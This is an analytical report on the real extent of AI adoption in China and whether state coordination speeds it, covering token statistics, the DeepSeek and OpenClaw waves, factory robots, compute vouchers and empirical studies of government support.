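The agency's numbers are at least consistent with one another. It counted about 21.1 quadrillion tokens in 2025, according to Xinhua's *China reports roughly 21.1 quadrillion token calls in 2025* (2026). That averages 58 trillion a day, which is plausible for a year in which the daily count rose from 1 trillion to 100 trillion.

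CCID's figure looks too low, unless it leaves out some kinds of use. ByteDance's Doubao alone processed more than 180 trillion tokens a day in the first half of 2026, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's AI Sector Attracts Over 95 Billion Yuan in Financing* (2026). In July the National Bureau of Statistics of China (2026) gave the national total only as several hundred trillion, which fits the broadcaster's number better than CCID's.

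Consumer chat cannot account for most of these tokens. Doubao had over 382 million monthly users, so 180 trillion tokens a day comes to about 470,000 per user. At about three-quarters of an English word per token, that would be some 350,000 words per person per day, the length of several novels.

That comparison is a little unfair, because a chatbot normally processes the whole conversation again before each answer, and those repeated tokens count too. If a user asks 20 questions in one conversation, with 100 tokens per question and 500 per answer, the total is about 126,000 tokens, including the repeats. All 382 million people would still need to hold almost four such conversations every day, and many monthly users do not open the app daily. Most of the tokens must come from somewhere else, such as video generation, ByteDance's own products, the software of companies that pay to use its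 models, and agents.

Agents probably explain much of the recent growth. According to Xing (2026), An Xiaopeng, a vice-president of Alibaba Cloud, said that in February 2026 the tokens agents used automatically overtook those people requested directly, and that by August they were five times as numerous. Suppose the national total was 140 trillion tokens a day in February and 500 trillion in August. Direct use would have risen only from 70 trillion to about 83 trillion, while use by agents would have risen from 70 trillion to about 417 trillion. This is an illustration, not an estimate, because Alibaba sells tokens and An did not say which services the ratio covers.

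A fairly small number of people with AI agents can use more tokens than a very large number who only chat. An agent uses so many because it rereads its instructions and files at every step, calls other programs, and checks the results. The agent OpenClaw can use several times to tens of times as many tokens as an ordinary model, according to Wei (2026), in *陸定調「Token」翻譯名「詞元」 截至3月日均詞元調用量已超140兆*. A failed task can use as many as a successful one. In November 2026, the livestreamer Li Jiaqi helped Alibaba sell 100,000 monthly memberships of QwenWork, an AI office tool, in half an hour. Global Times equates those memberships to 2 trillion tokens, or about 670,000 a day for each member.

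Tokens also differ greatly in value. Hu Jianbo, who heads a state institute for data research, told Xing that a million tokens may be worth a few yuan in general conversation but ten to several hundred times as much in medicine or finance. Guizhou province now gives companies up to 500,000 yuan towards the tokens they buy, which may encourage some use that they would not have paid for themselves.

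Token counts are more informative alongside a count of finished work, but no such count exists for China as a whole. A data company in Guizhou increased its token use from under 3 billion a day in January 2026 to nearly 12 billion in April, while its orders rose from under 70,000 to over 280,000, according to Xinhua's *Smart economy gains steam in China as token calls skyrocket* (2026). Both rose about fourfold, so the extra tokens probably reflected extra business.

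Tang (2026), in *China's data production hits 52.26 zettabytes in 2025*, reports official figures showing that Chinese organisations used 101 exabytes of data to run AI models in 2025 and 98 exabytes to train them. This was the first year in which running models used more data than training them. CCID interprets the change as a move from the laboratory to use across industry. The figures do show that people are using the models, but casual questions and redesigned factories would both increase the amount of data used to run them.

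### The rush to install DeepSeek

The first of two waves of enthusiasm for AI began in early 2025, after DeepSeek released R1. Hospitals, state-owned companies and local governments hurried to install the model, and foreign media reported this as evidence of very fast adoption. Within months, analysts had found that the use was limited and superficial, according to the *Foreign Affairs* article in Minval.

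Many of these institutions had installed an "all-in-one" machine, a server that came with the model and supporting software. These machines are quick to set up and keep data inside the building. Staff can type a question or paste in a document and get an answer. But unless engineers connect the machine to the institution's other systems, the model cannot look up a patient's test results, check for conflicting prescriptions, or add a note to the patient's file. A doctor instead has to copy the information in and the answer out, which may take longer than doing the task without AI.

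The main obstacle for small hospitals was data. Those that tried to use DeepSeek had no information systems that could collect and process the data it needed. Many clinics, especially rural ones, still kept patient records on paper, and others had electronic records that were incomplete or followed different standards. In the United States, by contrast, 95 percent of doctors use electronic records, which has helped hospitals build AI into treatment advice, risk forecasts and billing.

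R1 was already good enough to be useful, but the institutions first needed usable records and engineers to connect them, and a better model would not have solved that problem. Some of this work was unfinished in 2026. Liu Yi, a manager at China Telecom's AI company, told Xing that many datasets collected by local governments were fragmented and that their value to industry was not yet clear.

The *Foreign Affairs* account is the main evidence for why the rush stalled, and its details about missing records concern small hospitals. The same explanation may not apply to large city hospitals, which usually have more complete systems and more technical staff. It is also unclear how often staff used the machines. Even a stand-alone model can help an official draft a report.

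Some public bodies have since connected AI to a working process. In Liaoning, an AI agent helps the 12345 public service hotline route callers' requests to the right department. According to the blue book that Global Times reported on in November 2026, the agent is right more than 90 percent of the time and has cut response times by 30 percent. The hotline had an advantage over a rural clinic because requests arrive in a usable form and staff have a fixed list of departments to send them to.

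### The OpenClaw craze

Austrian developer Peter Steinberger built OpenClaw, the agent behind the second wave, and released it as open-source software in 2025. It runs on a user's computer, sends requests to an AI model, and uses other programs to complete a task. Users can ask it to build a website or sort job applications, whereas a chatbot would only give advice.

Ordinary people, more than institutions, drove the Chinese craze for the AI agent OpenClaw in early 2026. *The U.S.-China AI gap has closed*, an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, describes about 50 people waiting outside a technology company in Beijing for engineers to install OpenClaw on their laptops. Similar crowds formed in Shenzhen. One of those waiting, a human resources manager, hoped the agent would find and screen CVs, and said she was worried about falling behind. Tencent then built OpenClaw into WeChat,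 the app most Chinese people use for messages and payments.

Some people use OpenClaw for work. Zhao Yikang, a student in Macao, used it during an internship at an estate agency to make promotional videos and run social media accounts. Zhao later had AI build a company website in ten minutes for less than 5 yuan (70 US cents). These tasks suit an agent because mistakes do little harm, the results are easy to check, and the agent does not need access to an employer's records.

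OpenClaw was useful because it could open files and send messages, but this also meant it could leak them. Chinese authorities issued several warnings about this risk as installations spread. According to the *Foreign Affairs* article, security flaws and weak performance soon ended the excitement. The article adds that open-source tools attract enthusiasts who like to experiment, whereas small firms want standard products that are easy to install and update.

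The Associated Press, writing closer to the event, reported that interest had not faded despite the warnings. Both accounts could be accurate if interest fell later in the year. Another possibility is that people switched from OpenClaw to agents from large companies. Alibaba's figures, which show agents' share of tokens growing until August, support this explanation, as do QwenWork's sales. If people did switch, the end of the craze largely fits the *Foreign Affairs* argument, because customers chose packaged products, but Chinese offices still had agents.

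### Cloud services and business software

Firms that already rent cloud software can get AI as an added feature, so cloud use indicates how easily AI can reach a company's records. In the DigiChina forum, Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China puts the rate of cloud use at about 28 percent in China and roughly 60 percent in the United States. The figures come from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state-backed think tank.

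Schaefer attributes the gap to years in which state-owned companies and government agencies kept their computing on their own premises by default. The DeepSeek machines of 2025 were also kept on site. The *Foreign Affairs* article states that American firms are more than twice as likely to use the cloud as Chinese ones, which fits CAICT's figures so closely that both may come from the same source.

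Low cloud use is better evidence of limited AI use in small firms than in large ones. China Merchants Bank has built its own computing infrastructure, models and applications, so it can connect AI to its records without a public cloud service. The market research company IDC found that over 60 percent of leading Chinese companies had begun to put generative AI into core processes such as research, customer service and marketing, though "begun" may mean that only one team uses it. More than 30 percent had trouble controlling what they spent on it, which suggests that some had moved well beyond a trial. IDC published these results while advising companies to set up token budgets.

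Sales figures suggest that the software business is growing much more slowly than token use. Chinese revenue from cloud and big-data services rose by 10.2 percent in the first three quarters of 2026, according to ITHome's *今年前三季度我国数字产业收入超 32 万亿元，同比增长 14.8%* (2026). Businesses spent 21.2 billion yuan (about $3 billion) on AI agents in 2025. China's software industry had revenue of 15.48 trillion yuan that year, according to the People's Daily's *截至今年6月，中国日均词元调用量已突破五百万亿* (2026), so agents accounted for about one yuan in every 730. Because prices are low, spending understates use, but even after a large correction, agents would still be a small part of business software in 2025.

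### Robots and intelligent factories

China's lead is clearest in industrial equipment. It installed 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, or 54 percent of the world total. In 2025 it installed 354,000, or 59 percent, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *China Installs 59 Percent of World's Industrial Robots* (2026). Electronics factories installed 96,400 of these, carmakers 78,900, and metal and machinery firms 78,700. Chinese companies supplied 195,000 of the robots, or 55 percent, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026).

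These figures count new machines in a very large manufacturing sector, and China's position is weaker relative to its number of workers. The International Federation of Robotics (2026) puts China at 166 robots per 10,000 employees, behind the United States, Japan (446), Germany (449) and South Korea (1,220). This contradicts *The Economist*'s statement that China had more robots per manufacturing worker than almost any rich country. China has not taken its robots out of use, so the most likely explanation is that the two sources count workers differently.

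Most of these robots probably use little AI. A conventional industrial robot repeats movements an engineer has programmed, such as welding the same six points on each car door. It needs no AI as long as each door arrives in the same position. AI becomes useful when parts arrive in a jumble or vary in shape, because the robot then has to recognise each part and choose how to grip it. The International Federation of Robotics expects AI to become widely used in traditional industrial robots only over the next five to ten years. Robot installations are therefore good evidence of automation and of a future market for AI, but they do little to show that Chinese factories rely on AI now.

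The official ranking of intelligent factories has a similar problem, because a factory can become more "intelligent" through sensors, scheduling software and automatic vehicles, none of which has to involve AI. By 2025, China had over 8,200 factories at the advanced level and over 500 at the excellence level, according to Global Times. These levels sit between the basic level, which has 35,000 or more factories, and the top level, which has 15.

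CCID reports that the 500 or so excellence-level factories cover more than 80 percent of the main branches of manufacturing, which shows how a small number of sites can produce a high coverage rate. ITHome reports that the industrial internet, which connects machines to networks, has reached all 41 branches of Chinese industry. CCID also counts over 1,000 uses of Chinese chips and AI models across 20 industries, including steel and cars. These uses are better evidence of AI than a factory's grade, but CCID does not say how many factories share each use or how much of the work it covers.

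Humanoid robots depend much more on AI, because they have to move around and handle objects in places designed for people. More than 140 Chinese companies made them in 2025 and released over 330 robot models. AgiBot has made about 10,000, and Unitree sells one for $4,900, according to *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S.* (2026), China Innovation Watch's summary of Stanford University's annual AI Index.

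Few of these robots seem to do ordinary factory work. About 100 of AgiBot's humanoids run for up to 17 hours a day, but human operators control them remotely. IDC found in a study of robot hands that demand came mainly from humanoid makers, research and teaching, and training-data collection, while industrial use was still exploratory. The International Federation of Robotics does not expect humanoids to become general factory helpers in the near or medium term. American makers are at an early stage too. In one of the best-documented trials, a Figure AI robot at a BMW plant in South Carolina loaded over 90,000 parts in 11 months. It ran for about 1,250 hours, or less than four hours a day.

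### Evidence on productivity

If AI has changed how people work, output per worker or per hour should eventually rise. Most of the Chinese evidence comes from single workplaces. According to Xinhua, the Yueda textile company says an AI-driven overhaul of its Jiangsu plant more than quadrupled output per worker, cut energy use per unit by 15 percent and reduced processing costs by 26 percent. The plant also has automatic vehicles and new digital equipment. Xinhua doesn't report the AI's effect separately, so conventional automation might have produced the same gains.

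A court in Shenzhen said that its judges handled 50 percent more cases in 2025, partly with the help of an AI tool. The Associated Press, which reported the claim, did not say how much the tool contributed. More cases may have reached the court, or judges may have worked longer hours. The number of cases also doesn't measure the quality of the decisions, which one could check by looking at how many of them higher courts overturned.

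Neither Yueda nor the court compared its results with those of a similar workplace that had no AI. This matters because well-run and profitable organisations are more likely both to invest in AI and to improve without it. A stronger study would introduce the same tool at different times in similar plants or courts, and measure output, errors and costs before and after.

China's national productivity figures do not separate the effect of AI from other causes. Output per worker rose by 6.1 percent in 2025, according to the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *中华人民共和国2025年国民经济和社会发展统计公报* (2026). The economy grew by 5.0 percent, which implies that the number of workers fell by about 1 percent, so part of the rise reflects a smaller workforce. The rest combines any effect of AI with the effects of new machinery, better training and the movement of workers into more productive industries.

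## Whether state coordination speeds adoption

China's government does not run most of the businesses where it wants AI used, so it spreads the technology mainly by declaring AI a priority and rewarding the officials and companies that act on it. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, calls this method "call-and-response" in *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?* The leadership makes the call, and officials, companies, investors and universities respond with their own projects, hoping for promotion, subsidies or profit. It is hard to tell whether they would have adopted AI as quickly without the call.

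### From the State Council to the city

The State Council issued the AI Plus opinions in August 2025, but Sheehan reports that the NDRC, China's planning agency, wrote them. The NDRC had been steering AI policy across the ministries for about two years, and it also oversees the National Data Administration. Soon after the opinions came out, the NDRC and the National Energy Administration jointly issued a plan for AI in energy.

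Other ministries write plans for the industries they regulate. On 7 January 2026, MIIT published a plan for manufacturing and another for the industrial internet. The industrial internet plan calls for at least 50,000 enterprises to upgrade their industrial networks by 2028, according to Xinhua's *China unveils plan to deepen integration of industrial internet, AI* (2026). In June, the ministry issued guidelines for AI in communications, with 17 tasks and goals up to 2030, according to Global Times' *China's top industry regulator issues guidelines to chart AI and digital infrastructure* (2026).

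Provinces and cities then turn the national plans into local ones. According to American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition*, local officials win promotion by delivering visible results while in post, so they copy policies that seem to work elsewhere and try to outdo their neighbours. CNA's *China is betting on bigger tech hubs for growth* reports that by March 2026, Wuhan had drawn up an AI Plus task list, Shenzhen was promoting humanoid robots, and Shanghai and Zhejiang were pushing AI in manufacturing.

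Sheehan collected examples of what officials announced after the 2017 AI plan. A police bureau in a Beijing district spent 2.75 million yuan on software that tracks people on camera. A development zone in Nanjing put 8 billion yuan into an AI investment fund and offered research subsidies of 5 million yuan to every firm that moved in. Sheehan thinks that many such projects are wasteful on their own, but that the whole campaign can be worthwhile if the technology is useful in enough industries.

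### The manufacturing plan of January 2026

Eight agencies signed MIIT's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026). Besides MIIT, they include the NDRC, the internet regulator, the National Data Administration and the body that supervises the largest state-owned companies. Jiangsu, a manufacturing province north of Shanghai, published its own version in June. The provincial government's *Jiangsu Issues Implementation Plan for "Artificial Intelligence + Manufacturing"* (2026) summarises it.

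| Target for 2027 | National plan | Jiangsu |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models in deep use in manufacturing | 3 to 5 | No separate target |
| Models built for particular industries | Every sector | More than 10 in use |
| Industrial AI agents | 1,000 | About 100 |
| High-quality datasets | 100 | About 100 |
| Typical uses to spread ("application scenarios") | 500 | No separate target |
| Benchmarks for others to copy | 1,000 firms | At least 100 applications |

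The eight agencies want large state-owned companies to try AI first and to offer suppliers big sites to work on. Officials then choose benchmark firms and publicise their methods for smaller firms to copy. China Policy's *Beijing's special action to promote 'Artificial Intelligence + Manufacturing'* calls this approach "benchmark-and-replicate". An appendix suggests uses of AI for each industry, such as predicting equipment faults and automatically adjusting processes in steelmaking, and controlling kilns in cement making.

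Parts of the plan address the problems that stalled hospitals' rush to adopt DeepSeek. The agencies still promote all-in-one machines, but they also want companies to appoint chief data officers, and they want to develop service firms that know both AI and a particular industry. Such firms could connect a model to a factory's records, a step many hospitals never took with their own.

Most of the national targets are for numbers of products and showcases, so officials could meet all of them while the share of manufacturers using AI barely changed. Jiangsu province alone plans about as many datasets as the whole country, which also suggests that the national targets are easy or loosely defined.

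Jiangsu's targets for its factories come closer to measuring depth of use than a count of adopters does. By 2027, the province wants about 5,000 factories at the advanced level of the official ranking to use AI in over 20 percent of the relevant scenarios, and about 100 at the excellence level to use it in over 50 percent. But it wants at least 10,000 factories to assess their own AI uses, which leaves managers room to exaggerate. The national agencies announced their targets before they had a system of metrics for monitoring AI use, which they say they will set up.

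The plan includes no new central budget. The agencies intend to coordinate existing funding and use the national AI investment fund to attract other investors, which leaves local governments and firms to pay much of the cost.

### Data, pilot bases and compute vouchers

A factory needs thousands of labelled pictures of good and bad welds to train a model to inspect them, and few firms have enough of their own. The National Data Administration is trying to organise the supply of training data. According to Global Times, it has guided 106 lead organisations that develop industry datasets, 140 pilot organisations and a national network of data labellers in finding out what training data users need. This could help with the scattered data that Tang Jie of Z.ai complained about, but only if companies share records that their competitors could use.

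Pilot bases help with the next step in manufacturing, pilot testing, when engineers find out whether a method works outside the laboratory before full production. The eight agencies want national pilot bases for AI in important branches of manufacturing. At these bases, firms can develop solutions that others can copy. Jiangsu is building bases in Nanjing and Suzhou. A small manufacturer could then see a system working before paying for it, but would still have to adapt it to its own machines.

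Local governments also subsidise computing through vouchers. A firm rents time in a data centre to train or run a model, and the city pays part of the bill. Beijing pays 40 percent if the data centre uses Chinese-made chips and 30 percent if it uses foreign ones, according to American Affairs. The scheme promotes Chinese chipmakers as well as AI use, and these aims can conflict if the Chinese chips are slower or harder to program.

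The NDRC encouraged computing vouchers in guidance issued after a December 2023 meeting, according to *From Vouchers to Visas* (2025), a study from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank. At least 17 city governments later promised them, according to Silicon UK's *China Offers Start-Ups AI Computing Vouchers*. Most cover 30 to 60 percent of the cost and are worth $140,000 to $200,000, but Hangzhou has offered as much as $1.1 million. Shanghai also offers up to 500 million yuan over three to five years to leading scientists who set up new AI research institutions, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai to expand AI application by subsidizing computing power, LLMs, and more* (2025).

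FPRI considers the vouchers' scale limited. Beijing spends 100 million yuan a year on compute subsidies, enough for only about 70 to 100 vouchers of the usual size. Most of the benefit goes to companies that train or run their own models, while a workshop with paper records and no engineers gains little from a discount on data-centre time.

*The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) uses a mathematical model to examine whether such subsidies are worth their cost. In the model, the government pays a share *x* of the compute costs of two firms. The firms then fine-tune their AI more, their products improve, and consumers benefit. The net benefit is:

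gain to consumers − *x* × *c* × (*V*₁² + *V*₂²)

Here *c* is the cost of compute, and *V*₁ and *V*₂ are the amounts of fine-tuning the two firms do. Because the amounts are squared, a firm that doubles its fine-tuning quadruples its bill, and the government pays a share. Consumers always gain from the subsidy, but if better quality is expensive to achieve, the government can spend more than consumers gain. The formula leaves out the firms' profits, so it may undervalue the subsidy. The result is theoretical and doesn't show whether Beijing's vouchers cost the government more than consumers gain from them.

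### The national computing network

Vouchers make compute cheaper. The national computing network is meant to increase the supply of compute and make better use of it. The NDRC launched the main programme, "Eastern Data, Western Computing", in 2022, with eight hubs and ten clusters of data centres. Companies in coastal cities send computing jobs to inland provinces, where electricity is cheap and land is plentiful. The next step is software that finds spare capacity anywhere in the country and sends jobs to it.

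Construction of the national computing network was still speeding up in September 2026, according to China Daily's *China bolsters construction of national computing network* (2026). Under a further national plan, state telecommunications companies are to run most of the new data centres and at least 80 percent of components must be Chinese, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Exame's *China prepara plano de R$ 1,53 trilhão para expandir data centers* (2026).

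Computing power is harder to pool than electricity because a program written for Nvidia's chips may need a lot of work before it runs on Huawei's. RAND judged in 2025 that the Chinese alternatives to American AI software were too immature to replace it fully. Idle Huawei chips in one province may therefore be of little use to a company elsewhere that built its software for Nvidia's.

### What coordination can speed up

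Coordination probably helps most when a company cannot act until the state does. Robotaxis are a good example, because existing law did not allow for driverless cars. In the DigiChina forum, Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, explains that Chinese regulators set aside areas for trials and then worked out rules on liability, insurance and technical standards. By March 2026, robotaxis had spread to more than 20 Chinese cities, while American regulators had allowed commercial services in only six, although Waymo and others had begun testing years earlier. This is good evidence that Chinese officials removed a legal obstacle sooner, though a count of cities does not show how many cars were running or how many people rode in them.

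Sheehan calls a related benefit "policy as permission". An official who tries AI under a national campaign is less likely to face punishment if the project fails. The State Council also wants copyright rules "suitable for AI development", and Sheehan thinks this could encourage judges to give companies more freedom to train models on copyrighted work. Giving officials and judges this kind of permission costs the government little money.

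A steady national aim can also reassure investors and suppliers. A company that builds inspection software for steelworks must spend for years before it sells much, which is less risky if it expects state-owned steelmakers to keep buying. The eight agencies plan to use existing policies that help makers of new equipment, materials and software find their first customers. Governments in China already buy about $5.6 billion of AI a year.

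RAND expects state support to speed up China's AI progress, mainly through research, talent, subsidised compute and applications. It lists industry-wide tools, such as investment funds, pilot zones and state-backed laboratories, and tools for particular uses, such as local government purchases of drones and smart-city systems. But it attributes most of the industry's growth to innovation by private companies, and says the state makes those companies more competitive.

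American Affairs makes a stronger case, pointing out that the United States has no national voucher programme and no equivalent of AI Plus. Its best example of a province that found a useful role is Guizhou, a poor mountain province that hosts data centres and has cheap hydropower and a mild climate. The essay credits central planning with making western provinces specialise, but later says that the provinces with specialised roles had no instructions from Beijing and followed their natural advantages. If the later statement is right, Guizhou might have attracted many of its data centres anyway, although the national programme probably helped with power lines and network connections.

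### Surplus data centres and misallocated chips

The competition that spreads a policy quickly also leads many places to build the same thing. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China writes in the DigiChina forum that local governments raced to build data centres to meet digital targets, often without checking whether the area had enough electricity or any customers. Some sites ran at only 20 to 30 percent of capacity, according to Notebookcheck's *China expands AI subsidies with computing power vouchers to boost SME adoption*, and officials hoped that vouchers would help fill them. Through these vouchers, local governments paid customers to use capacity that other governments had built.

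This waste is more serious for AI than for office parks, because China cannot freely buy additional advanced chips. RAND considers the distribution of AI chips to companies inefficient and counts it among the wasteful parts of China's policy. Schaefer traces part of the problem to state bodies' habit of keeping their computing on site, which left many small data centres competing for the same limited supply of chips. Small centres cannot use those chips as efficiently as Alibaba or Huawei could in a large cloud, and Moonshot could have served its customers with any chips that sit idle in county data centres.

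In July 2025 Xi Jinping publicly asked whether every province needed to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles. The 15th Five-Year Plan, approved the following March, calls for "orderly construction" of computing infrastructure, which Schaefer interprets as Beijing taking back control over where data centres go. The eight agencies also warn manufacturers against "rat race" competition, in which so many firms enter the same business that hardly any make money.

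Beijing can restrain data centres more easily than duplicated AI projects. A data centre needs land, a grid connection and chips, so a planner can refuse permission. It is much harder to stop 20 cities from each paying for a slightly different model for the textile industry. The same officials still have to show results under AI Plus, so their incentives have not changed much. Ling Chen, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, told CNA that policy still concentrates on supply, and that demand may not match it.

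### Sheehan's and Singer's doubts

Sheehan believes that call-and-response worked for the internet in the 2010s and for AI after 2017. Unlike Jeffrey Ding, he thinks China has been very good at spreading technology over the past 20 years. He is more pessimistic about AI Plus because local governments have less money. He cites Rhodium Group figures showing local government revenue falling from about 25 percent of GDP in 2015 to a projected 19 percent in 2025, mostly because of lower income from land sales. Some local governments have not paid their employees and contractors.

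Private investors have also pulled back. Chinese AI companies raised about $25 billion in 974 deals in 2021, but only $8.6 billion in 510 deals in 2024. Sheehan thinks the crackdown on technology companies and other erratic policies between 2018 and 2023 broke investors' trust. Losing private investment could do more damage than losing subsidies, because the best Chinese start-ups usually avoided government money and its paperwork. He thinks the earlier campaigns worked mainly by getting private investors excited.

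Scott Singer, also of Carnegie, is more pessimistic in *China Wants to Integrate AI Into 90 Percent of Its Economy* (2025), whose full title adds that the plan "won't work". Mobile payments and food delivery already worked when China promoted them, and companies needed money mainly to find customers. AI still needs further development in each place that uses it. A hospital, for instance, may need months or years to fit a model to its procedures, its computer systems and the law. Singer expects most projects to stall unless investors are willing to wait that long.

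The point about integration fits what happened to the DeepSeek machines in hospitals. Singer's title is less fair to the State Council's 90 percent target, which is a penetration rate for devices, agents and other applications, not a share of the economy. Sheehan considers the target nearly impossible to reach and impossible to measure. China could therefore announce success in 2030 even if Singer is right about hospitals and factories.

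Lack of capital is a weaker reason to expect failure than it was in September 2025. MiniMax and other AI companies have since raised large sums on the stock market, and banks have increased their lending to technology firms. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society writes in the DigiChina forum that some banks aim to expand loans to innovative companies by about 30 percent, and that loans to small and medium-sized technology firms had reached 3.63 trillion yuan by the end of 2025. But much of this money will go to chipmakers, model developers and firms that have nothing to do with AI, so it may not reach the specialists who connect models to hospital records.

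Sheehan says China may still spread AI widely over five to ten years, perhaps faster than the United States. He would credit that to an economic recovery, technology that is cheaper and easier to use, and stubborn entrepreneurs. He expects a policy like AI Plus to have most of its effect within about two years, or by late summer 2027.

### Official worry about jobs

The risk of unemployment also gives the government a reason to slow some uses of AI. In the AI Plus opinions, the State Council asks officials to assess the risks to employment and to steer innovation towards areas that can create jobs. Sheehan had not seen such a high-ranking document deal directly with unemployment from AI before. Taxi and ride-hailing drivers in Wuhan had protested against Baidu's robotaxis, and Sheehan had heard rumours that the NDRC was increasingly worried and had commissioned a large study. Singer put youth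 unemployment at over 17 percent.

The NDRC is responsible for spreading AI but is reportedly worried about the job losses that could follow. Local officials face the same problem on a smaller scale, since a mayor gains from a new AI project but suffers if drivers protest because it has put them out of work. Officials may therefore prefer projects that add a service, such as a chatbot for public enquiries, to projects that let a factory employ fewer people. That would raise adoption figures with little effect on output per worker.

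### Why policy counts prove little

Outsiders often measure China's coordination by counting policies. *Artificial Intelligence, Domain AI Readiness, and Firm Productivity* (2025) identifies 1,343 regional policies from 2016 to 2022 in a legal database, while *Artificial Intelligence, Lean Startup Method, and Product Innovations* (2025) finds 3,231 provincial policies from 2011 to 2020 on government websites. The totals depend on where the researchers looked and which words they searched for. Even counts of AI mentions in the same documents differ. Martin Chorzempa's counts imply a nearly ninefold increase between the last two five-year plans, whereas American Affairs puts it at almost fivefold.

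Both papers use policy counts as an instrumental variable to estimate how AI affects firms. They assume that provincial policies lead firms to invest in AI but affect the firms' results in no other way, so if firms in provinces with more policies do better, the researchers can credit AI. The method also assumes that officials' decisions to issue policies are unrelated to how local firms were going to perform. That is doubtful if provinces with strong technology companies issue more AI policies, or if officials sometimes use a policy to claim credit for growth already under way, as Sheehan suspects. *Domain AI Readiness* includes a partial check, which tests for a link between policies and productivity among firms that had not invested in AI. This check can reveal some other effects of policy, but it cannot show that policy caused the investment.

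Spending totals measure effort, and some of the money pays for things that firms would have bought anyway. Meeting a target doesn't prove that state coordination sped up adoption either, because AI became cheaper and more capable worldwide while Chinese officials were promoting it. In *Who Can Change Course?*, a review of research on national control of AI, Tran (2026) points out that an official announcement is evidence that someone has a mandate. Showing that a programme works requires evaluating it.

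### Studies that compare firms and places

The most careful study of state support, *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022), compared Chinese facial recognition companies that had won police contracts. Some contracts came from areas with many high-resolution street cameras, which gave the companies a lot of video for training their software. Over the next three years, these companies released about two more commercial software products than companies whose contracts came from areas with few cameras.

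Because every company in the comparison had a police contract, the benefits of having the state as a customer should largely cancel out. The two groups had also released software at similar rates beforehand, and the researchers ruled out several other explanations, including access to capital and political connections. This is good evidence that government data helped companies develop products, but it does not show how many shops or offices used them. Police video is also unusual because the state has far more of it than any company does, which is not true of steelworks data.

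In *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI*, Beraja, Peng and colleagues (2024) examined government investment funds, which put about 23 percent of their money into AI firms. The funds tended to choose firms that had produced less software than those private investors chose, but the state-backed firms increased their software output faster after the investment. SCCEI, a Stanford research centre, reports in its summary *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China* that 71 percent of firms with both kinds of investor had received government money first.

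The researchers think private investors treat a government investment as a sign that officials favour the firm. But a firm that starts small can grow faster in percentage terms without catching up. A firm that goes from two products to four grows by 100 percent, yet falls further behind one that grows by 50 percent, from 20 to 30. Government funds may also invest before private investors because they choose younger firms. The researchers defined AI firms extremely broadly, counting 1.4 million from registration records, when an official count in late 2026 was just over 6,600. SCCEI says it is unclear whether the results justify the cost.

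Cheng, Xu and Yang find in *The Rise of Government Venture Capital in China* that a reform of government funds led to more private investment, which supports the idea that state money attracts other money. Their result, too, is about financing companies, not customers using AI.

China's AI pilot zones seem to offer a better test, because the government set them up in different cities at different times. Zhai and Huang of Hunan University of Science and Technology compared listed companies inside and outside the zones from 2009 to 2022, before and after each zone opened. They found that companies in the zones improved their environmental performance, and they attributed the improvement to AI adoption. But they measured adoption by whether a company was in a zone. Their results may show that something about the zones helped companies, but cannot show that the zones led companies to use more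 AI.

The government's choice of pilot cities also makes the results hard to generalize. *Policy Experimentation in China* (Wang and Yang, 2025) examines the country's policy trials since 1980. More than 80 percent took place in areas more economically developed than average, according to the working-paper version. Local politicians put in extra effort during the trials, which officials elsewhere did not repeat when the policies went national. A successful AI pilot in Suzhou may therefore be weak evidence of how the same policy would work in a poorer city.

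The central government does not fully correct for this. In a summary of *Policy Experimentation in China*, Wang and Yang report that a trial was more likely to become national policy if the local government had a windfall from land sales during the trial, even though the windfall had nothing to do with the policy's merits. The eight agencies run the same risk when they choose benchmark factories. Factories with good managers, complete records and money to spend are the most likely to impress them, but a small supplier that copies those factories' methods may benefit much less.

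A better study of AI Plus would compare firms that narrowly qualified for vouchers with firms that narrowly missed out, and record how often each group used AI a year later. Cities that score applicants already have most of the information needed.

### How much of the spread came from private firms

The timing of consumer adoption suggests that private companies drove it more than state coordination did. The number of users recorded by CNNIC jumped after DeepSeek released R1, before the State Council issued the AI Plus opinions. Over the next six months, China gained about a third as many new users. Growth often slows once the keenest people have joined, so the smaller number does not mean that AI Plus failed. But the opinions cannot have caused the earlier jump, although the government had been using the AI Plus slogan since 2024.

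For part of this period, the state held AI back. According to Sheehan, the internet regulator effectively blocked the wide release of chatbots for the first eight months of 2023, then made companies wait months for approval. It began to simplify the process in 2024. Some of the growth that followed probably came from demand that the regulator had delayed, so the government may have helped adoption most by easing its own restrictions.

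*AI as "Co-founder"* (2025) compares the number of new firms in areas of China that were already active in AI with the number in matched areas nearby. After ChatGPT appeared, the AI-active areas gained about 4.3 more new firms per quarter than their matches. For small firms alone, the gain was about 6.6, which implies that fewer larger firms started up there. Neighbouring areas usually have the same city government and subsidies, so local policy is unlikely to explain much of the difference. The study measures new firms, not AI use, but its results suggest that entrepreneurs responded to the technology itself.

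The state has had more influence over hospitals, local governments and state-owned companies, which answer to officials and account for a large share of the demand for DeepSeek's models. Many people there installed AI quickly and then used it little. The evidence is thinnest for private manufacturing, which matters most for AI Plus. MIIT has not published a pre-plan figure to compare with its adoption figure of "over 30 percent" for larger manufacturers, so outsiders cannot tell whether adoption sped up after January 2026.

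## How much computing power and money China commits

Huawei's output of AI chips in 2026 is probably 1 to 4 percent of the American total, yet China has received about 10 percent of the AI compute installed worldwide since 2022. These figures are compatible because the first covers only one company's production in a single year, while the second covers everything the country has accumulated over several years. Neither includes the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Estimates of China's AI spending also vary widely, from 4 to 26 percent of the American level.

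### How Huawei's chips compare with Nvidia's

Huawei designs China's leading AI chips, the Ascend series. According to Epoch AI, Huawei's main chip for 2026, the Ascend 950, does about half as many calculations per second as Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022. Nvidia's B300 is 6.75 times as fast as the Ascend 950, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia's best chip to be about 17.5 times as fast as Huawei's in 2027.

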